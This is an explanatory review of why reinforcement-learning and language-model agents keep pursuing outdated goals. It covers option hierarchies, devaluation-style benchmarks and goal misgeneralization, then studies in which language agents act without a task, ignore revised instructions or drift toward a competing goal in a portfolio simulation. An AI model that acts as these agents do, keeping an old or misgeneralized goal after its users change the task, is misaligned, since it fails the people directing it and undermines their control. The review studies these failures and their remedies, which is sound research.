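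Dezfouli and Balleine modeled action sequences as options, but made them more rigid than most. An option's inner policy usually depends on the current state, so an option for leaving a room still works if someone has moved a chair. In their model, the second key press depends only on the sequence, not on which machine appears. They argue that ordinary options would have predicted much the same second choices as a flat arbiter, and those predictions did not match what people did.

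### How an agent learns an option

The agent must first learn which options are worth having, a problem called option discovery. It cannot consider every possible sequence, because with two actions the number of sequences doubles with each additional step. Dezfouli and Balleine had shown earlier that reward prediction errors could control which sequences form. The dopamine signals that others interpret as training stored values could therefore be building habitual action sequences.

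An agent can learn the inner policy in two main ways, which have different consequences when its objective changes. It can reward the policy separately for reaching a particular place, such as a doorway, and the resulting skill remains useful as long as the new objective also requires going through doorways. Or it can train the policy on its main reward, in which case the old objective influences every step. A language agent can also store a skill as code that worked before and run it again later. If that code includes a step that only the old task needed, the agent will repeat the step, much as it may continue a familiar operation after its instructions have changed.

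The agent can learn the outcome model from experience. After each run of an option, it moves R(s, o) part of the way toward the total reward from that run, much as the model-free update does for a single action. The agent can therefore plan by comparing the cached expected rewards of its options. It could instead estimate each reward by simulating every step of the option with its world model before each choice, but it would lose much of the time that the option saves.

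### Three changes at the fork

Suppose each branch of the fork is ten steps long, with the reward at the end, and the agent has one option for each branch. Each option runs to the end unless interrupted. Each step subtracts 0.02 from the return, which doesn't affect the choice because the branches are equally long. After training, the outcome model predicts a reward of 1 for the left option and 0.5 for the right. The reward on the left then falls to 0.25.

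| What happens | Rewards the agent compares | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The left option's outcome model gets the new reward before the agent chooses | 0.25 and 0.5 | It goes right at once |
| The new reward enters the outcome model after the agent has started left | 1 and 0.5 | It walks to the end of the left branch, then goes right on its next trip |
| The new reward enters the step-by-step world model, but not the outcome model | 1 and 0.5 | It goes left on this trip and on later ones |

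In the first case, the agent adapts without new practice because it has already learned to follow the right branch. A major advantage of the hierarchy is that a designer can redirect the agent by changing one number, without altering its skills.

In the second case, the agent has good reason to go left when it chooses. Its mistake is to continue after the news arrives, and this lasts only until the option ends.

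In the third case, the agent correctly compares two numbers at the fork, but one of them is wrong. A step-by-step search with the same world model would find the reward of 0.25. If the agent corrects the outcome model only from its own trips, it adapts as slowly as a model-free cache. The rats that kept pressing after long training may have had a similar problem, if their estimate of the whole sequence did not include what they had learned about the food.

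### An old objective inside a well-chosen option

The hierarchy account also predicts that outdated actions can persist inside a correctly chosen option, where an observer could easily miss them. Suppose the option for going right includes a two-step detour to pick up a token, which the old objective rewarded but the new one does not. After the designer corrects both outcome models, the agent still goes right, because that branch is better by far. But it also still makes the detour, losing 0.04 on every trip.

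In a test that recorded only which branch the agent took, the agent would appear to have adapted completely. The new objective controls the choice between options, but the inner policy of the correctly chosen option still reflects the old one. More accurate estimates at the fork would not remove the detour, because the agent has no option that follows the right branch without it.

A flat arbiter could also leave the detour in place, but it would make a separate decision there, which the planner might control even if habit had controlled the turn at the fork. With a fixed sequence, choosing to go right should produce the whole detour. Making the agent choose its actions one at a time, with the same world model, would test whether the fixed sequence causes the detour. If the detour then disappears, the old objective was stored in the option. If it remains, the world model probably still assigns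 a value to tokens.

### Interrupting an option

The obvious remedy for an option that continues too long is to let the agent stop it early. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of the best alternative and stops if the alternative is better. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that an agent that interrupts its options this way does at least as well as one that always finishes them, if the values it compares are correct.

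At the fork, whether the agent should turn back depends on how far it has gone when it learns that the left reward has fallen.

| Steps already taken to the left | Reward minus remaining cost if it continues | Reward minus remaining cost if it turns back and goes right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The agent should therefore turn back if it has taken six steps or fewer, and otherwise continue. Finishing an old course of action is sometimes the best choice under the new objective, so it isn't always a sign of persistence.

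To decide whether to interrupt an option, the agent has to evaluate steps that the option was supposed to let it take automatically. If each comparison carries a penalty of 0.005, checking after each of the first nine steps adds up to a penalty of 0.045 per trip. The agent gains at most 0.21 by turning back, when it learns of the change after one step. If the reward changes during only one trip in a hundred, checking gains at most 0.0021 per trip on average, which is less than the penalty. A single check after the third step would be worthwhile only if the probability of a change by then were above about 4 percent.

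An agent can avoid most of this work by checking only when it receives an unexpected signal, as the professor did when he noticed his mistake. The check then has to finish before the next action. Dezfouli and Balleine compare this with experiments in which people must respond quickly to one signal but hold back if a second signal follows. People can usually stop if the second signal comes soon enough. By the same reasoning, a planner is more likely to stop a habit if it works out the correct action quickly. Shorter options reduce the problem because the agent makes a new choice sooner, but they require more planning.

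Interruption can fail if the agent uses one estimate to start an option and another to check it. Suppose the outcome model still gives 1 for the left option, while the step-by-step world model has the correct reward of 0.25. The agent turns left, checks the world model after one step and returns to the fork. If it then consults the outcome model again, it turns left again and could go back and forth indefinitely. The agent therefore also has to correct the outcome model when it checks, so that it goes right on its return to the fork.

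## Does a world model make behavior follow a changed reward?

The fork calculations suggest that an agent can keep pursuing an old reward even when it has a world model, which lets it work out what a change means before it acts. Researchers have since tested this on trained agents, and several of the best-known agents with world models either kept pursuing the old reward or stopped pursuing any reward effectively.

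### A devaluation test for machines

The main test, called Local Change Adaptation, comes from van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*. They modeled it on experiments that neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit. The agent moves through an environment with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. T1 gives a reward of 4 at first and 1 later, while T2 always gives 2. These are the rewards at the fork multiplied by four. Around T1 is a zone that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. The test has three phases:

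- In phase 1, T1 gives 4. The agent starts from places all over the environment and trains until its behavior settles.
- In phase 2, T1 gives 1. The agent always starts inside the zone, so it experiences nothing of the rest of the environment.
- In phase 3, T1 still gives 1, and the agent again starts from places outside the zone.

By the end of phase 2, the agent has had ample opportunity to learn that T1 is now worse than T2. It should therefore head for T2 from almost anywhere outside the zone, even though it has not left the zone since the reward changed. A purely model-free agent cannot do this, because its stored values for places outside the zone change only when it visits them.

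Keeping the agent near T1, like making rats ill away from the lever, is meant to let the subject learn about the outcome without repeating the behavior that used to lead there. But the rats could not practice any part of that behavior before their test, whereas the agent repeatedly takes the last few steps to T1, collects the lower reward, and keeps learning. It can also replay old experience or plan during this period. An agent may therefore pass after tens of thousands of training steps, which is weaker evidence of flexibility than a rat's immediate change. An agent that fails does so despite having had far more opportunity to adapt than the rats had.

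To measure performance in phase 3, Van Seijen and colleagues paused training at intervals, started the agent about midway between the end points, and recorded how often it reached T2. Their score, called regret, is the share of trips that failed, summed over the training steps. An agent that succeeds on half of its trips for 2,000 steps and on all of them afterwards has a regret of 1,000. A regret of 0 means the agent had already adapted when phase 3 began.

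The weakness of this score is that the agent can relearn in phase 3 by making complete trips, as almost any learning agent can. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, therefore tested agents during phase 2. They switched learning off, started the agents from all over the environment, and checked only whether the agents came close to the best possible reward. This is more like an extinction test, because the agent cannot correct its behavior during the test.

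### Three planners, one of which adapts

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple planners in a grid world where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Each planner stored its world model and its values in tables. To act, it looked ahead with the model and used the stored value of the state it would reach. After each real step, it also used the model to update the stored value of one state.

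| How far each prediction of the model reaches | State whose value the planner updates | Adapts in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Any state, chosen at random | Yes |
| One step | The current state | No |
| Two steps | Any state, chosen at random | No |

All three did about equally well in phase 1, so their scores on the original task gave no sign of the difference.

The planner that updates only its current state has the first of four failure modes that Wan and colleagues describe. Suppose the left branch of the fork is ten steps long and the agent spends phase 2 in the last three. The values of those three states fall to 0.25, but the agent never updates the other seven, so a one-step lookahead at the fork still finds a stored value of 1 on the left. The world model contains the new reward, but no update carries it back to the fork. Updating states at random solves this problem, much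 as Dyna's replay does, because it includes states the agent is not in. This failure therefore supports the account in which planning trains the cache between decisions.

The second failure mode affects the planner with the two-step model, which predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action. The second step of that prediction depends on what the agent usually does. Suppose the agent stands one step before the fork and can either walk on or take a side door worth 0.3. It has always turned left at the fork, so its model predicts that walking on leads to the left branch. Once the value of that branch has fallen to 0.25, the agent takes the side door, although walking on and turning right would give 0.5. The model's predictions include the habit of turning left as if it were a fixed property of the environment. This resembles the hierarchy account, in which a planner evaluates a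 practiced sequence as a whole and does not consider other ways of continuing it.

Van Seijen and colleagues had measured how costly such models are, using regret in a similar grid:

| How far each prediction of the model reaches | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | Regret after phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps | 34,510 | 34,770 |

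Longer predictions helped an agent that started with no experience, but the agent with the five-step model got no benefit from what it had learned in the earlier phases. So a design that helps an agent learn one objective faster can make it harder for the agent to follow the next one.

In phase 2 of the experiment by Wan and colleagues, a model-free agent still went to T1 and collected a reward of 1, while the two planners that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. For the planner that updates only its current state, a likely reason is that values had dropped inside the zone but were still high just outside it. The planner would approach the zone, find that the next step looked bad, and turn back. An agent with partly corrected values can therefore do worse under the new reward than one that follows its old habit.

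### MuZero on a hill

MuZero searches with a learned world model. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was standing almost still at the bottom. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for a model-free method. Its model therefore helped, but MuZero had not adapted by the start of phase 3, even though the task was far simpler than the games it was known for.

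Wan and colleagues attribute part of this to the first failure mode. When MuZero searches before an action, it also estimates the current state's value and stores that estimate with the experience. It later trains its value network on the rewards from the next few steps plus the stored estimate for the state reached after those steps. For trips from phase 1, the stored estimates still reflect a reward of 4 at T1, so replaying these trips in phase 2 trains the network on the old values again.

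Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations per step made little difference, which fits the fork calculation, where extra simulations only confirmed an outdated value. Adding moderate noise to the search's prior made it consider less usual first actions and reduced the regret. With too much noise, MuZero no longer learned the right behavior at all. The cooperation account would predict both results for a planner that depends on cached values and a cached prior.

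MuZero can also rerun its search on old experience with its latest networks (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*). This procedure, called reanalyse, replaces the stored estimates with new ones. It should weaken the first failure mode, provided the world model has learned the new reward.

### Too much memory or too little

PlaNet plans every action and has no learned policy, so it should adapt to a changed reward if outdated habits are the only problem. Van Seijen and colleagues could not test this because PlaNet never learned Mountain Car. That task takes 80 to 120 steps, whereas the tasks with rare rewards on which PlaNet had previously succeeded took 10 to 15.

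Wan and colleagues gave it a shorter task, steering a simulated arm to one of two targets from camera images, and also tested DreamerV2. One version of each agent kept all its memories when the reward changed. The other had its memory cleared at that point and refilled with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither version of either agent adapted in phase 2, and the reward predictions of their world models show two reasons why.

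In the agents that kept their memories, old rewards mixed with new ones, so the predicted reward at T1 stayed too high. This interference, the third failure mode, continued into phase 3, where both agents still did poorly even though they could now visit both targets. DreamerV2 did not switch to the better target even when the researchers extended that phase considerably.

The agents with cleared memories predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but their predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong, because all their new experience came from the zone. This catastrophic forgetting is the fourth failure mode. Clearing the memory is equivalent to giving the agent a signal that its task has changed, and even with that signal, an agent needs a way to identify which of its memories are still accurate. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues later got both agents to adapt by deleting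 only old memories from places near where new ones were collected.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also explain why designers could overlook these faults. To do well on a task that stays the same, an agent needs its model to be accurate only along the paths it usually takes. Even a small change in reward may move the best path somewhere else entirely, and the model then has to be accurate there too.

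The replay account fits the third and fourth failures best of the brain accounts, because both failures arise from what the agent rehearses. The competition account does little to explain them. An arbiter could not have helped PlaNet, which already planned every action. Among the animals, PlaNet most resembles the rats that had not tasted the sucrose again after their illness.

Wan and colleagues showed that an agent can avoid all four problems if its model is simple enough. They started with a version of Dyna that represents each state by a list of features, so that learning about one state changes the predictions for only a few others. This version failed because it planned from artificial states that never occur in the task, so they changed it to plan from states it had visited. The modified version came close to the best possible reward in phase 2 of a Mountain Car task. It needed a large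 store of visited states, since a small one soon filled up with states from the zone. When the researchers replaced the feature lists with neural networks, the agent no longer adapted properly.

### Separate models for separate places

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a different remedy and created two harder versions of the test. In the first, all rewards vary randomly around their averages. In the second, the zone around T1 also becomes slippery in phase 2, so actions there sometimes don't have their usual effect.

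Their agents divide the environment into regions with similar rewards and learn a separate model for each. They always ended up with three regions, one around T1, one around T2 and one for everything else. A classifier detects rewards that do not match earlier experience. The agent then discards its old memories for the affected region and retrains only that region's model, so learning about T1 cannot overwrite what it has learned about T2.

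With this change, a Dyna agent, PlaNet and Dreamer all adapted in the original test and the harder ones, faster than agents that deleted nearby memories. A simple implementation needed about three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent, but a second needed only about the same amount because it shared one network between the regions and separated only the parts that predict rewards.

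This success depends partly on how the test is designed. The environment has two clearly separate reward locations, and a drop from 4 to 1 is easy to detect even when rewards are noisy. If a designer changed what counts as a good result everywhere at once, grouping places by their old rewards might not help much. The agent would have to discard most of its reward predictions, although its knowledge of how actions lead from place to place would still be correct.

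The agents that failed, MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, all date from 2020 or earlier. Later agents may do better, but some have kept the features that caused the failures. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) reports that DreamerV3 still trains its policy entirely on imagined sequences. According to *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), Dreamer agents fit their world model to sequences drawn uniformly from stored experience, and the policy is ineffective if the model is too inaccurate. Old and new rewards would mix in such a store, as they did in DreamerV2. This is a reason to expect the same failure in DreamerV3, but only a test could confirm it.

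### What MuZero's model represents

An agent might also have trouble with a new objective if its world model contains only what mattered for the old one. MuZero's model predicts future rewards, values and policies, but not what the agent will see. Hamrick and colleagues note that it learns only from these predictions. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), its internal states can represent a situation in whatever way helps with them.

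Suppose that each branch of the fork also contains a blue or red flag, whose color has never affected the reward. MuZero's training does not require it to represent the color. If the designer then starts rewarding the agent for reaching a red flag, searching with the old model will not identify the better branch. A model that predicts images would have to represent the color, so the designer might need to retrain only its reward predictions.

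Even for the original objective, the model may be accurate only near the agent's usual behavior. He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. For many situations in each task, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the actual total for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely the agent was to perform a sequence, the larger the model's error. Errors also grew as predictions got longer, even for the agent's own policy.

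They then tested how well the agents could plan with these models. To keep the value network from influencing the results, they replaced its estimates with the rewards from continuing each line of play with random actions. When the prior gave every action equal weight, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout, and worked only partly in the pole task. The learned prior improved the search by steering it toward familiar actions, whose results the model predicted better.

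Hamrick and colleagues found a similar failure, which pointed to poor value estimates for unusual situations. The world model itself is a second weakness, according to He and colleagues. A designer might give all actions the same prior to test whether the prior carries the old objective. In MuZero, the result may be misleading, because the search could choose badly if the model is wrong about unfamiliar actions, even if the model contains the correct new reward.

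*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), a later analysis of two board games and three Atari games, is more favorable. It confirms that the model becomes inaccurate over longer predictions, but finds that MuZero still plays well because the search corrects errors as it goes. This is compatible with the earlier result. When the objective stays the same, the prior keeps the search among familiar states, where small errors can be corrected, but a new objective may require the actions whose results the model predicts least accurately.

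These findings support a strong form of the cooperation account. A habit can directly influence a planner's choice by favoring some actions, but it also determines what experience the agent collects and so what its world model contains. Removing the habit afterwards does not add the knowledge missing from the world model.

### When the agent learned a different goal

In the examples so far, each agent learned to obtain the reward its designers intended, and then the reward changed. Goal misgeneralization is a different failure that can look the same from outside. The agent performs capably in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though they rewarded the right thing throughout.

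Langosco and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also describes. They trained an agent in a video game that rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end of the level.

Only the coin's position had changed, not its value, so this is not devaluation. A devaluation experiment starts with an outcome that the animal is known to want. A hungry rat wants food before any training, for example, so the experimenters know what to devalue. The game-playing agent initially had no interest in coins, and training could have led it to pursue anything that regularly went with the reward. Collecting the coin may never have been its goal, so its behavior after the move may not show that an old objective persisted.

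The agent in this experiment was model-free, but a world model would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. If every coin in training lies at the end of a level, a model that predicts reward for reaching the end is as accurate in training as one that predicts reward for touching a coin. An agent that planned perfectly with the first model would also run past a coin placed elsewhere. None of the three brain accounts explains this failure, because they concern how an animal uses what it has learned about an outcome, and here the agent may have learned about the wrong outcome.

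*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when training can leave such a mistake in place. In its example, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which leads to the same behavior as the true goal in most training mazes. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, and the mouse can get a reward of at most 1 per maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 per maze on average. Training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible average may therefore produce this mouse, which would fail almost everywhere if the cheese were usually somewhere else.

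Their remedy is to change which mazes the agent trains on. For each maze, they define regret as how much more the best possible policy would earn than the agent does (this is not the regret of the Local Change Adaptation test). A second program looks for mazes with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with cheese away from the corner have the highest regret, so they soon dominate its training. They prove that an agent whose worst regret is close to the minimum also does nearly as well as possible on any mixture of these mazes. In their experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralized less than agents trained the ordinary way, but still misgeneralized in some cases.

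The method works only if designers can create the revealing mazes and reward the agent correctly in them. It also helps only with the goal the agent is training for. An agent that has correctly learned to seek cheese could still keep seeking it after the designer starts rewarding something else.

### Old goals that survive new training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when designers do train an agent for a second goal. Their model-free agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents to reach one object only. They trained another 96 to reach one object and then a second, with three million steps per object. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

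The agents' choices between objects were orderly, although they had never been trained to make such choices. A single score for each object, calculated separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often. These predictions were correct for about 90 percent of the pairs that had not been used to calculate the scores. Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than color did.

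Agents that had trained twice still favored features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. Such an agent could look fully retrained in a maze that contained only the second goal, because the older preference would appear only when it had a choice. Cached values would be expected to produce this result. The second stage of training did not include the first object, so the agent never learned that reaching it no longer earned the reward.

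The first goal also affected how the agents learned the second. If both goals were red, red became more attractive, but the new shape gained much less value than it would have if the color had also been new. As a result, two agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders could end up with different preferences. Learning by prediction error produces a similar effect, because once red predicts the reward, little error is left for learning about the shape.

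These mazes are small, and Brown and Young did not test agents that plan. But a planner with a learned reward model could have the same problem if it never encountered the first object during the second stage of training. Its model would still predict a reward for reaching that object, so better planning would only get it there more efficiently.

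## Do language agents change their actions when the task changes?

The agents in the earlier tests learned their objective from rewards, whereas an agent built on a language model usually receives its objective as text. At each step, the model reads a task description, a record of earlier actions and their results, and the current situation, then writes its next action. A user can therefore change the objective with one sentence, but this works only if that sentence determines the action even when everything else the model reads still suggests the old action.

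An agent can fail at a new task without persisting in the old one. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) describes agents whose users revised or withdrew requests during a conversation. The agents often correctly left a withdrawn goal out of their final answer. When a user replaced one value with another, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong part of a command. An agent can also succeed without adapting. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of agents that navigate websites, some agents that were never told about the change still met the final request, more often when the user had withdrawn something than after other changes. Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) found in *AgentChangeBench* that high accuracy did not guarantee that an agent coped well with changed goals. To detect persistence, an experiment has to record whether the agent takes the action that suited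 the old task.

### Acting without a task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, first removed the task altogether. They used three text-based simulations: a household, a set of school science experiments and an online shop. From recorded attempts they took 400 situations, replaced the task description with the meaningless string "xxxx" and left everything else as it was. The instructions allowed the model to ask the user a question instead of acting. Most responses were actions anyway:

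| Share of responses that were actions | Household | Science | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

Some of these actions may have been sensible, because opening a cupboard can help with many tasks. Buying a product without the requirements is harder to defend. In the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged in 920 of its 960 actions that the requirements were missing. Another language model judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing details.

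The models acted more often when the situation suggested a particular next step. For example, the obvious next step for an agent holding a phone in front of a closed safe is to open the safe. In such household situations, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 percent of its responses, compared with 28.9 percent when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In the science simulation, the figures were 60 and 2 percent. The difference was much smaller for some other models, which acted nearly every time in both kinds of situation. The hierarchy account describes something similar in rats, where the food from one action triggered the next action in a practiced sequence.

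When the goal is missing, an agent can infer one from an earlier action. For example, after the record showed a click on "grey" on a page selling curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was unknown but that grey must have been a requirement because it had just selected grey. It then bought the curtains.

The models also rarely asked questions when the task description was only damaged, meaning incomplete or contradictory. Liu and colleagues ran 2,250 complete attempts with damaged descriptions in which the agent could ask for clarification, and in 82 percent of them it never did. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 84 percent of the science tasks with the full description and 52 percent with the damaged one. It asked nothing in 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one.

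### A new task in an old situation

The placeholder test shows that a model can act without a goal, but not that an old goal persists. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which is closer to outcome devaluation. They took a recorded situation and the action that followed it, then changed the task so that the action was wrong. For example, if the recorded action selected blue, the new task might be to select red on the same page. They built 458 such cases and used the simulations to confirm that the new task was achievable. They then counted how often a model gave the recorded action anyway.

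They tested seven models before and during fine-tuning, which here means further training to reproduce recorded responses. Each model trained separately for each simulation. After 800 steps, persistence had risen in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation. The exception was Qwen3-4B in the shop. The table gives results for four of the models:

| Old action under the new task, before and after fine-tuning | Household | Science | Shop |
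|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The increase resembles the effect of long training on rats. But models that have not yet learned the simulation may rarely give the recorded action even for the original task, which could explain part of the increase. Invalid responses also count as not persisting. Persistence still rose in 20 of 21 combinations between step 20, when the models had already had some practice, and step 800. A better measure would compare how often the models give the recorded action under the new task and under the old one.

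Liu and colleagues suggest that during fine-tuning the model can learn to predict a recorded action in two ways. It can buy a product after checking it against the task, or buy whenever all the options have been selected. Both reproduce the recorded purchase, much as running to the end of the level and seeking the coin earned the same reward in the video game. Liu and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. During fine-tuning, attention to the task description fell overall, while attention to the current situation rose. Other parts of the input can carry information about the task indirectly, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model uses the task less.

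Like fine-tuning on recorded responses, reinforcement learning can increase persistence. It raised Qwen3-4B's persistence from 1.4 to 12.6 percent in the household, from 0.5 to 2.6 percent in the science simulation and from 10.0 to 34.8 percent in the shop.

### A penalty for ignoring the task

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to fine-tuning. For each recorded response, the program measures how poorly the model predicts it under the original task (L_old) and under a similar but different task (L_new). Both are average negative log-probabilities, so a higher number means that the model finds the response less likely. The ratio ρ = L_new / L_old shows how much the task matters to the prediction. The penalty is:

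penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ_start − log ρ_now)

Suppose that L_old is 0.6 and L_new is 0.9 before training, a ratio of 1.5. After some training they are 0.2 and 0.22, a ratio of 1.1. The model now assigns high probability to the recorded response almost regardless of the task. The penalty is about 0.09, but it would be zero if the ratio had stayed at 1.5 or above.

The researchers then had the models make complete attempts at kinds of task or product that they had not trained on. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty raised the average success rate from 42.5 to 47.6 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1 to 52.6 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8 to 40.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Persistence was also lower with the penalty in Qwen3-8B, the only model for which they compared it under the two methods. The gain in success disappeared when the program chose the second task at random instead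 of choosing a similar one, perhaps because the recorded response was already unlikely under an unrelated task.

A related reinforcement learning method lowered persistence in the shop from 34.8 to 28.4 percent, which was still nearly three times the rate before training.

### Goals that change during a trading simulation

The task-replacement test changes the model through training while holding the situation and its history fixed, whereas other experiments keep the model fixed and let the history grow. For *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and every stock suited either that goal or the competing goal of profit.

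Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. To measure it, Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure or earlier goal. If the agent invested 80 percent of its available money in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, its drift through action was 0.2. They also scored drift through inaction, based on how many unsuitable stocks the agent failed to sell.

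In one version, the agent received emails and news articles that favored the competing goal but never ordered it to switch. All four models drifted, and stating the goal more forcefully greatly reduced the drift. In a second version, the agent had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 simulated quarters as a means to its real goal, reducing emissions, and then return to that goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for this kind of failure, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal.

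Drift grew with the time spent on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Across the models, drift through inaction was usually larger than drift through action. For example, an agent might buy the right stocks with new money but keep the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, but its score for drift through inaction was 0.72 after 64 quarters with added pressure.

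Arike and colleagues then changed the history to find the cause:

- They replaced it with one repeated token of the same total length. Drift was mostly much lower, so the distance from the original instructions was not the main cause.
- They replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless sentences. Drift tended to rise with the number of such sentences, as if the agents were copying the pattern, but most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.
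- They erased the history but left the portfolio as it was. Drift no longer grew with the length of the earlier phase.

The last result is the clearest because the model, its instructions and its holdings stayed the same. The growing drift must therefore have depended on the record of earlier trades.

Those models date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer ones in the same simulation with a slightly different score:

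drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable − unsuitable) / total

Here "suitable" and "unsuitable" are the amounts invested in each kind of stock. An agent with 80 percent in suitable stocks and 20 percent in unsuitable ones has a drift of 0.2. The score measures the agent's current holdings, so it can return to zero after a mistake.

Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted from their assigned goal in 30 quarters. Some did drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the same direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a longer run where the goal changed, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Unclear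 instructions explain some failures, since GPT-5-mini sold its old stocks reliably only when the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. But the instructions in the longer run also covered existing holdings, so a lack of clarity on this point doesn't explain the failures there.

In the simplest test, the researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the original instructions to ask for lower emissions and let the same model continue for ten more. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. Nothing in the conversation showed that the goal had changed, so a model that kept pursuing profit may have overlooked the new instructions or given more weight to the record of its own behavior.

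The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ordered a queue of patients, most models that took over a run that had already drifted from its goal recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio.

### A key that opens nothing

An agent can act on an old tendency even if nothing in its history supports it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door, and it always got through. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75 percent of them went toward the key.

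In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent in the same maze without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. The agent hadn't used a key earlier in the run, so it could not have been repeating its own earlier actions. But the instructions explained what keys were for, which may have suggested picking them up. To separate these possibilities, researchers could replace the key with an object that is explained equally well but has no such association.

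### When reinforcement learning weakens a habit

Reinforcement learning increased persistence in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but it can also make a model more likely to abandon a familiar action. For *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games, so they knew exactly how strong each habit should be. In these games, a key usually opens a chest but fails by chance one time in five. In 5 percent of games, the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, opens the chest.

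After k failures, the probability that the key no longer works is:

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. With one attempt left, switching is the better choice once the probability exceeds about 44 percent, so the agent should try the key twice and then use the hammer. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer with probabilities close to these figures, because the hammer was chosen at similar rates in the games they had learned from. Afterwards, their probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22 to 10 percent after one failure and rose from 56 to 77 percent after two.

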